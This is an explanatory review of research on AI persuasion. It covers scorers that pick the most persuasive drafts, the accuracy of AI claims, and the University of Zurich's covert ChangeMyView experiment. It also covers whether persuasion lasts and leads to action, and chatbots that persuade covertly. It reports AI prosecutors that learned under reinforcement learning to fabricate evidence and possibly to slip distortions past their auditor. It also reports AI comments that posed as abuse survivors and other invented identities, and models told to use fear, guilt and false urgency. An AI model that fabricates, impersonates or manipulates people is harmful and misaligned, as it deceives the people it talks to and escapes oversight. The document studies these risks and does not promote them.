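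A conversation's *information density* is the number of checkable claims the AI makes in it. Despite the name, this number is not divided by length, so a model can raise it by writing more.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their average claim count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their average accuracy rating correlated with the search model's at 0.84. Agreement is probably somewhat lower on ordinary messages, because the researchers picked messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from completely inaccurate to completely accurate, and extreme cases are easier to agree about.

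All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without selection. The fact-checkers therefore did not test whether the method works equally well on Llama's replies or on replies the scorer had chosen. An error that is the same for all replies cancels out when selected replies are compared with unselected ones, but an error that depends on writing style would not.

### What changed when the scorer chose the replies

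The table gives the effect of each method on the number of claims and on the share of them rated accurate, with 95% intervals.

| Method and models | Extra claims per conversation | Change in share accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama, Study 2 | 1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Fine-tuning, Llama, Study 2 | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |
| Selection, commercial, Study 2 | 0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
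| Selection, commercial, Study 3 | 0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |

On the Llama models, selection produced conversations with more factual claims, and those claims were slightly less accurate. On the commercial models, neither change was statistically significant, although the increase in claims in Study 3 came close.

Conversations in Study 2 contained about five claims on average, and roughly three quarters of the Llama models' claims were accurate without selection. If selection raised the number of claims from 5 to 6.15 and cut the accurate share from 75% to 73%, it added about 0.7 accurate claims and 0.4 inaccurate ones to each conversation.

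The drop in accuracy is less certain than the rise in the number of claims. The researchers could score accuracy only in conversations with at least one claim, and about a quarter of the Llama conversations had none. Because selection added claims, it probably also changed which conversations had a score. If it added one doubtful claim to some conversations that would otherwise have had none, average accuracy would fall even if accuracy in all the other conversations stayed the same.

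Other ways of raising persuasion reduce accuracy far more. When prompted to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The March version's claims were also about 12.5 points less accurate than the August version's.

Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without a clear gain in persuasion. This shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. One likely reason for the gain in accuracy is that the Llama models learned to write more like GPT-4o, which was more accurate and produced most of the fine-tuning conversations. The fine-tuned models also never received the factual prompt, which lowered accuracy in several commercial models.

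### How much of the gain the extra claims explain

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information. Their main evidence is that, across the eight prompts, those that led to more claims also tended to move opinion further, with a correlation of 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The pattern was the same when they used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the claim count. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models.

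By the same figures, extra claims appear to explain only a small part of the gain from selection. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain on the Llama models. Even at the top of the interval, they would add 0.44 points, less than a fifth of the gain. For the commercial models in Study 3, extra claims would account for about 0.1 of the 0.8 points.

The scorer must therefore have been choosing replies mainly for something other than the number of facts. It may have given higher scores to replies whose facts were more relevant to what the person had just said, or to replies that were clearer. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, selection raised both claims and persuasion on the Llama models, and raised both by less on the commercial ones. But the increase in claims is too small to account for the increase in persuasion unless the added claims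 were several times more persuasive than usual.

The 0.30 figure is an uncertain estimate of the effect of one more fact, because the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. The factual prompt also included instructions to correct misconceptions, use analogies and build a logical case, any of which might persuade people.

The pattern has clear exceptions. In Study 3, a prompt to emphasize what other people believe produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic instruction to be persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the August version of GPT-4o when neither had the factual prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, Grok-3 should have been about 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.4.

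A direct test would randomly assign people to replies that make the same argument at the same length but with different numbers of facts. Researchers could also have the scorer choose only among drafts with the same number of claims. If most of the gain remained, the scorer would have to be selecting for something other than the number of claims.

### Whether false claims persuade

Selection made the Llama models both more persuasive and less accurate, so the false claims may have contributed to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in Study 2 with about 3,600 people who talked to Llama-3.1-405B. The model had the usual factual prompt for about half of them, and for the rest it was instructed to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth.

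The instruction to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 points. Its estimated effect on persuasiveness was −0.73 points (interval −1.74 to 0.28, p = .157), so the instruction is unlikely to have made the model much more persuasive.

This is a weak test of the effect of falsehood itself, though, because the share of accurate claims fell only from about 75% with the prompt that called for high-quality facts to 73% with the prompt that told the model to fabricate. The fabrication prompt also left out much of the factual prompt's advice, such as anticipating misconceptions, which may have made its messages less persuasive.

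The researchers also compared average opinion change across all the experimental conditions. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no significant positive association between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion in any study. In Study 3, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no increase.

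Conditions with many inaccurate claims often had other weaknesses, so the results don't show that people see through false claims. In Study 1, for example, the smallest models were both the least accurate and the least persuasive, probably because they argued badly in general.

Both results fit the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues favour, that false claims are mostly a by-product of supplying more facts. A model pushed to include more facts runs out of those it can state reliably and starts making errors, and a scorer that predicts only opinion change doesn't check for them. The errors still misinform readers, even if they aren't what persuades them.

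The 500 conversations that the researchers' random forest predicted would be most persuasive contained 22.5 claims on average, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. Selection can't explain most of this increase, because it added about one claim per conversation at most. The factual prompt and the choice of model had much larger effects.

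### Training a model on belief change alone

A scorer can only select from the drafts a model already writes. If only 1% of drafts contain an invented statistic, most sets of twelve will have none for the scorer to pick. Training the model on the same objective doesn't have this limit, because it changes what the model writes.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied this kind of training in simulations, using the game that Cheng and colleagues built from Old Bailey trials. A small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and gave the probability of a guilty verdict after each of three turns.

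The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that receive high rewards. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

Before training, the prosecutor made about one fabricated claim per game against a juror who started at 10%. After 100 training steps, it made more than six. A claim counts as fabricated if the evidence list doesn't support it, which is much easier to identify than a false claim in an open political conversation. Training also made the smaller model more persuasive, raising the average increase in the juror's probability from 49 to 86 percentage points. Both models also fabricated substantially more in two games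 they hadn't trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition advice.

Some of these fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked whether particular fabricated claims were true, the trained prosecutors accepted more of them than the untrained ones did.

The juror in these games was another language model, so the results do not show that fabrication persuades people. In 8,800 further games, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The UK experiments found no such association among people. The juror model could not see the evidence list or look anything up, so it had little reason to doubt an invented witness. A prosecutor trained on this juror may learn to tell lies that work mainly on models.

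Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. They gave the prosecutor definitions of 11 forbidden tactics, including fabrication and telling the juror what to believe, and in some versions also trained it on clean examples. The prosecutor used fewer forbidden tactics at first, but the improvement faded as training on belief change continued. Teaching it to recognize fabricated claims made it nearly perfect at spotting them but hardly reduced its use of forbidden tactics.

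Penalizing the tactics directly worked better. An auditing model looked for each forbidden tactic, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Combined with the definitions and with examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, this penalty reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 72% for the 4B model and 61% for the 8B model. Training still made the increase in the juror's belief 31% larger for the 4B model and 49% larger for the 8B model, compared with about 75% and 130% without any remedy. The remedies therefore removed more than half of the persuasion that training could add.

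The penalty also reduced pressure tactics more than it reduced distortions such as fabrication. The true improvement may be smaller than measured, because the model that audited the prosecutor during training also measured the results. The prosecutor could have learned, in part, to write distortions that this auditor missed.

An operator who selects among drafts could apply the same idea without retraining anything, by lowering the score of any draft in which a fact-checking model finds a false claim. If false claims add as little persuasion as the UK results suggest, this might reduce persuasiveness very little. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this approach.

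### Whether manipulative replies have more influence

A scorer could also select replies that exploit readers but contain nothing false, such as ones that make people feel guilty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether such tactics work. It had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards with arguments for one side.

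The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and in the other, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to use manipulative tactics and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive.

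Despite this difference, the two versions' effects did not differ significantly in the policy experiment, where both changed more opinions than the cards did. But the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and switched more people's preferences about supplements.

Despite the policy result, manipulation may have increased Gemini's effect on opinion, because the study could detect only a fairly large difference in that effect. It recorded whether each person's opinion had strengthened or switched sides, which is less sensitive than measuring how far it moved, and each group in each domain averaged only about 1,100 people.

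Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to have less influence, while those in which the model maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings tended to have more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

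If these correlations reflect what persuades people, a scorer trained on measured opinion change would learn to avoid replies that appeal to guilt and favour those that malign other groups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the selected replies for factual claims but not for manipulative cues, so it is unknown whether their scorer did this.

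## The Reddit ChangeMyView experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in debates on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. The people reading them did not know they were in an experiment. The AI comments changed people's stated views several times as often as human comments did. However, every AI comment had been selected from 16 candidates for its predicted persuasiveness, so the experiment cannot show how much of their success came from selection.

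### How the experiment worked

The debates took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a *delta* (Δ). The researchers measured persuasion by the share of their comments that earned one. The main source for the experiment is their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

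For each new post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web to check whether a good answer would need knowledge of anything after December 2023. If not, the researchers' software randomly assigned the post to one of three arms, balancing the arms by post topic and readability.

In the generic arm, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote replies using only the post. In the personalization arm, the same models also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned arm, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on past comments that earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.

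Every arm then used the same selection procedure. The models wrote 16 candidates, and an LLM judge compared them two at a time in a single-elimination tournament. A tournament takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. The winner was posted on Reddit after a delay of at least ten minutes.

A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content. The registered plan, which the political scientist Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed this review to happen shortly after posting. If the reviewer objected to a comment, the team would delete it and discard the post from the study.

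### How often the comments earned deltas

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They excluded 583 that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
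| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Regular commenters were people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

If the three arms were about the same size, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts, a rate of 15%. News reports usually gave a lower rate. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%.

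Both figures can be right because they cover different comments. The larger total includes comments on posts that later disappeared. It probably also includes many that hardly anyone could see, since Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A shadow-banned account can still post, but Reddit hides its comments from other users. Subtracting the smaller figures from the larger ones shows that the roughly 1,300 comments outside the analysis earned about 67 deltas, or 5%.

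Follow-up replies in the same debates explain little of the difference. After the experiment became public, the forum's moderators released an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. It contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost always commented only once per thread. The archive also covers several hundred more threads than the 1,061 posts in the abstract. Some of these threads may date from after the analysis, because the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running.

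The 15% figure is the better estimate of how well the comments worked when people could see them, but it leaves out more than half of the posts. Munger argues that this exclusion could explain the entire effect, because the comments may have worked best on the posts that remained. For example, people who had no interest in changing their minds may have been more likely to delete their posts.

The exclusion may well have inflated the rate, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the AI and human comments. Even if none of the 583 excluded posts had produced a delta, the AI comments would have earned about 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

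### What the tournament may have added

All three arms used the tournament, so its contribution has to be estimated indirectly. It depends on how well the judge could predict which candidates would earn deltas. If the best of the 16 candidates has a 70% chance of winning each match, it wins the four-round tournament 24% of the time (0.7⁴), compared with 6% if the judge chooses at random.

A judge can be useful without finding the best candidate, because it still eliminates many poor ones. Suppose it picks the better of any two candidates 70% of the time, and that their quality follows a bell curve. The winner will then be 0.86 standard deviations better than the average candidate. With a perfect judge, the figure would be 1.77, so the 70% judge achieves about half of the possible gain.

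The table shows estimates of the delta rate that unselected comments would have earned, calculated backwards from a rate of 17%, roughly that of the generic arm. The estimates are based on an assumed standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the candidates' chances of earning a delta.

| How often the judge prefers the better candidate | Chance that the best candidate wins | Winner's average advantage (standard deviations) | Delta rate without selection |
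|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0 | 17% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.45 | 15% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.86 | 14% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.22 | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 | 10% |

The published results fit every row equally well, and they would also fit a judge that made the comments worse. If the judge picked the worse candidate 70% of the time, perhaps because it favored polished essays that posters found tiresome, unselected comments would have earned deltas about 20% of the time.

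The researchers don't name the judge model in their abstract or give its instructions, and they report no check of whether the candidates it preferred earned more deltas. They could have tested the judge without posting anything by pairing each delta-winning comment they already had with a comment on the same post that had earned none, then counting how often the judge picked the successful one. A score near 50% would have been a clear warning that the judge couldn't recognize persuasive comments. A high score would not have guaranteed good choices among AI candidates, which are probably more alike than comments by different people.

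The closest evidence from elsewhere is the UK result for commercial models, where selection increased the persuasive effect by about 6%. If selection raised the generic arm's rate by the same proportion, the rate without selection would have been about 16%. This estimate is rough because a delta is a different outcome from movement on an opinion scale. The Reddit judge may also have had a wider choice, since three different models wrote the candidates, but the UK scorer had the advantage of training on measured opinion change.

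The tournament also complicates the comparison between arms. The community-aligned comments earned deltas 7.8 percentage points less often than the generic ones, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 15 points if the arms were equal in size. Fine-tuning on successful comments may have made the model less persuasive, or the judge may have had less variety to choose from, since 16 candidates from one fine-tuned model are probably more alike than 16 from three different models.

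Personalization appears to have added 1.2 points, but the interval runs from about −7 to 10, so the experiment was far too small to show whether the posters' details helped. The judge's role is also unclear, because the researchers say the writing models received the profile but don't say whether the judge did.

### The comparison with human commenters

According to the abstract, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers did not randomize this comparison. Every post in the experiment received an AI comment, and the human figure comes from ordinary comments on the forum.

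The comparison favours the humans in one respect. The researchers counted only direct replies to a post, and counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion that followed it. A person could therefore succeed after several rounds of argument, or because someone else joined in and made a better point. The AI accounts rarely had a second chance in the same thread. The researchers also report that the results held when they controlled for how soon after the post a comment appeared.

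Differences in effort, however, favor the AI comments. Half of those in the archive were at least 226 words long, and all were serious attempts to persuade, while the human average includes people who wrote only a quick objection. Munger points out that few people would write as much as the models did, and he dismisses the 99th-percentile result as meaningless because it doesn't account for effort or truth.

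The experts had each earned at least 30 deltas, so they knew how to argue on the forum and had presumably put some work into it. The generic comments still did better than about 96% of them. This is decent evidence that the procedure could outperform committed human debaters at earning deltas, though it is weak evidence of how the two would compare with equal time and equal rules.

The models could invent a life story, so the rules were not equal. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the software developer Willison quotes a planned prompt that told the model not to lie about facts or real events but allowed it to make up a persona and past experiences. One account claimed to have a Hispanic wife and described how her relatives had immigrated to make a point about immigration control. Willison argues that the results may show only that debaters, human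 or machine, do better when they can fabricate personal stories.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived AI comments and found that 43% adopted an invented identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model has. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads, so differences in topic may explain part of the contrast.

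Selection may have made the invented identities more common. If the judge favoured personal stories, it would have tended to pick candidates that contained them, even when only a few of the 16 did. This can't be checked against the rejected candidates because the archive contains only posted comments. It is also unclear how much the stories helped, which could be tested fairly by forbidding them on a random subset of posts.

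Deltas are also an imperfect measure of persuasion. Posters award them unprompted and without payment, which is an advantage over survey answers, but a delta can mark a small concession. In an example from the abstract, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects awards a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored. That may be a real change of mind about part of the question, or it may be mostly politeness. A delta is also a yes-or-no outcome that the poster announces in public soon after reading the comment, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

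The people awarding deltas had also asked for counterarguments. Persuading them is easier than persuading someone scrolling past a campaign message, so an 18% delta rate does not mean the same comments would change the minds of 18% of voters. The rate cannot be converted into points on the UK experiments' 100-point scale either.

### A design that would isolate selection

The experiment could have measured the effect of selection with a small change to its procedure. The models would write 16 candidates for each post, and the judge would run its tournament as before. The software would then randomly assign each post to receive either the winner or a candidate picked at random from all 16.

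Two of the original study's problems would need fixing. The reviewer should approve both comments before the draw, so that the review can't remove more comments from one group than from the other. The analysis should include every post in the draw and count those that later disappear as earning no delta. Otherwise, a comment that annoyed a poster into deleting the post would be left out of the results instead of counting as a failure.

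The test would need about 2,300 comments in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 14% to 17%. That is about 4,600 comments in total, more than four times the 1,061 posts the researchers had. If they had divided their 478 analysed comments evenly between the groups, they could have reliably detected only a very large increase, such as from 10% to 19%.

Researchers could avoid the forum by running a survey that shows consenting readers either the selected comment or a random candidate and measures their opinions before and after. This would detect smaller effects than deltas can. If the Zurich team kept the rejected candidates, someone could still run this test using those comments.

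### Consent, impersonation and the aftermath

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public on 26 April. In a post titled *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team wrote that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They gave examples of accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that one account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

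The people who received these comments had not agreed to take part. In the personalization arm, a model also profiled users from their posting histories. Its prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers argued that the experiment had to be covert because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users would not ask for consent. These are reasonable arguments for studying covert persuasion, but they don't justify breaking a public forum's rules. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave a covertly persuasive chatbot to one of three randomly assigned groups of study participants, and that group's attitudes barely moved over eight weeks.

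The argument justifies the fake identities even less. The researchers could have kept the accounts covert without letting the models pretend to be abuse survivors, and the comparison with human commenters would have been more informative. They had also promised to review every comment for harm, so the reviewers either missed the comment from the supposed survivor or considered it acceptable.

The university's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging in advance and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators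 also say the researchers originally planned arguments based on values and switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again.

The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to advise against publication, arguing that a published paper would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks to users minimal.

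Other researchers disputed that assessment. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers have to inform participants about even low risks.

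Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. By the end of April, the researchers had decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

As a result, the only evidence on delta rates is a short abstract, without a full paper or dataset to support it. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the style of argument in the comments, but they could not check the differences between arms because the archive does not show which arm or model produced each comment. No reanalysis of the delta rates appears to have come out by early December 2026.

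## Whether the gains hold outside paid surveys

The UK experiments measured the gain from selection among people who were paid to hold a conversation and gave their opinion as soon as it ended. A campaign needs opinions to stay changed until polling day. It often wants people to act on them too, and it has to reach people who have no reason to talk to its chatbot. The Reddit experiment reached people who weren't paid, but it can't show how much selection added.

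### How long the effect lasts

In the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later. The researchers measured this in Study 1, before they introduced selection, so it is unknown how long the added gain from selection lasts.

Three other teams measured opinions again after AI conversations, also without selecting messages by predicted persuasiveness. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) covered opinions on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants in the US. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured attitudes to social media in a preliminary test for their eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the people who had talked to AI models or expert human persuaders about ten UK policies.

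| Persuasion | Time until follow-up | Share of immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI, UK Study 1 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI, college tuition | 5 weeks | 57% |
| AI, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| AI, ten UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, the same ten policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These percentages depend partly on how researchers measure opinion. The 57% comes from an average of three questions about tuition and benefits. On the tuition question alone, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 points immediately and was still up by about 5 points a month later, less than 40% of the original effect.

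If the gain from selection fades as fast as the rest of the effect did in Study 1, the 2.32-point gain on the Llama models would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.0 points after a month, and the 0.63-point gain on commercial models to about 0.25. If they faded at the rate seen in the longest follow-up, the two gains would fall to about 0.3 and 0.1 points within a year.

Some evidence suggests that a better persuader's advantage can last. In the ten-policy study, AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. But that study compared AI with humans and did not test the effect of using a scorer. A scorer's advantage could be less durable, because the UK scorer was trained to predict opinions at the end of the conversation. That training gave it no basis for scoring a reply with an argument the person will remember above one that wins polite agreement.

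Surveying Study 2's participants again could have tested whether the gains lasted. If 40% of the gain on the Llama models remained and opinions varied no more than they had at first, about 4,100 people in each group would have been enough, and the study had more than 9,600. For commercial models, the remaining gain would have been so small that the test would have needed about 56,000 people per group.

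A campaign could also send several selected messages and hope that their effects add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a single short article or video clip from partisan media could affect opinion for up to a week. The researchers concluded that properly testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would require an unrealistic number of respondents. Testing this for the much smaller gains from selection would be even harder.

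### Whether changed opinions lead to action

AI conversations can change what people do, at least when acting is easy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to argue for real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. The petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform and asylum seekers' right to work. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate site and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

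The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and 19.7 points in March 2026, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the 2025 experiment, participants also donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment. The models worked from prompts, and the paper describes no selection among drafts.

However, the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in 2025 (95% interval about −0.5 to 0.5), and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in 2026 (about −0.6 to 0.8). The intervals are wide because there were so few conditions, so there could still be a moderate correlation.

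In 2026, the prompt telling the model to supply facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes but the smallest effect on signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Someone who picked the strategy that changed attitudes most would have got fewer signatures than someone who picked at random. The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because in 2025 the factual prompt and a set of randomly generated prompts had about the same effect on signing.

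One likely reason is that attitudes and signing changed in different people. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who did. More facts about child poverty may persuade a sceptic, but a supporter who hasn't signed yet probably needs a reason to sign now.

A scorer trained on attitude change may therefore choose the wrong message when the goal is action. The r in the earlier formula would then be the correlation between a draft's score and its effect on signing. Suppose that effect has a standard deviation of 2 points among twelve drafts. Selecting with a scorer trained on signing, with r = 0.5, would gain 1.6 points. A scorer that predicts attitude change equally well would gain only about 0.3 points if the effects on attitudes and signing correlate at 0.2 and the scorer's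 errors are unrelated to signing. If the two effects correlate negatively, selection would reduce the number of signatures.

This example assumes that drafts differ the way prompts do, which nobody has tested. Among twelve replies to one person under one prompt, a clear reply may beat a muddled one on both outcomes. An operator who wants signatures would still do better to train the scorer on signatures.

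Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their prompt in a similar way for the charity experiment, in which AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what each gift would achieve, partly because this strategy had worked in the petition experiments. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more. The paper again describes only prompting, so this advantage is not evidence for selection. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers.

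Prompting can also change what people choose to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that put those books near the top. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered its figure to 40.7%. These are large effects on a real but minor choice, and most participants preferred $1 to the book they had picked.

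### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Persuasion is much weaker when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 US voters a custom-built assistant and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

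Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.069. The single conversation in which the persuasion was open moved it by 0.36. In a vote on payments of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the difference comes from how rarely basic income came up. The assistant raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers tried to encourage the topic partway through by adding economic news stories and suggested topics to the site. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter even fewer arguments.

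Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Even among people who received a persuasive conversation because of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. In the conversations where basic income came up, the sentences that named it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Such brief mentions leave little room for the facts and rebuttals that make longer conversations persuasive.

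The experiment prompted the assistant to persuade covertly but did not select its messages for persuasiveness, though a second model checked whether each mention of basic income seemed forced, and the software removed forced closing paragraphs. If selection had increased the covert effect by between 6% and a third, the range found in the UK experiments, it would have added 0.002 to 0.011 standard deviations. Even the larger figure is below the experiment's standard error of 0.018.

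A scorer might increase influence further by favouring drafts that raise the subject more often or argue harder. But even with the restrained version, people rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case.

A company that ranks replies by how much users like them could even make its chatbot less persuasive. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated replies under both the covert and the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model trained on general user preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. A company that chose replies with such a model would tend to reject the drafts that argue most openly.

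### The cost of starting a conversation

A campaign can invite people to talk about politics instead of waiting for rare openings, but invitations cost money. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting Americans. Ads on Meta's platforms produced conversations at $3.68 each, including about 5 cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to talk cut the total to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39.

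The estimated cost of persuading one voter is $48 to $74 through AI conversations and $100 through campaign video ads. The first figure assumes that each conversation would have the same effect as in the study's survey, where support was still up by about 5 points a month later.

This comparison greatly overstates the case for chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in the real world, while an ad keeps 1%. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median answer was 14%. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

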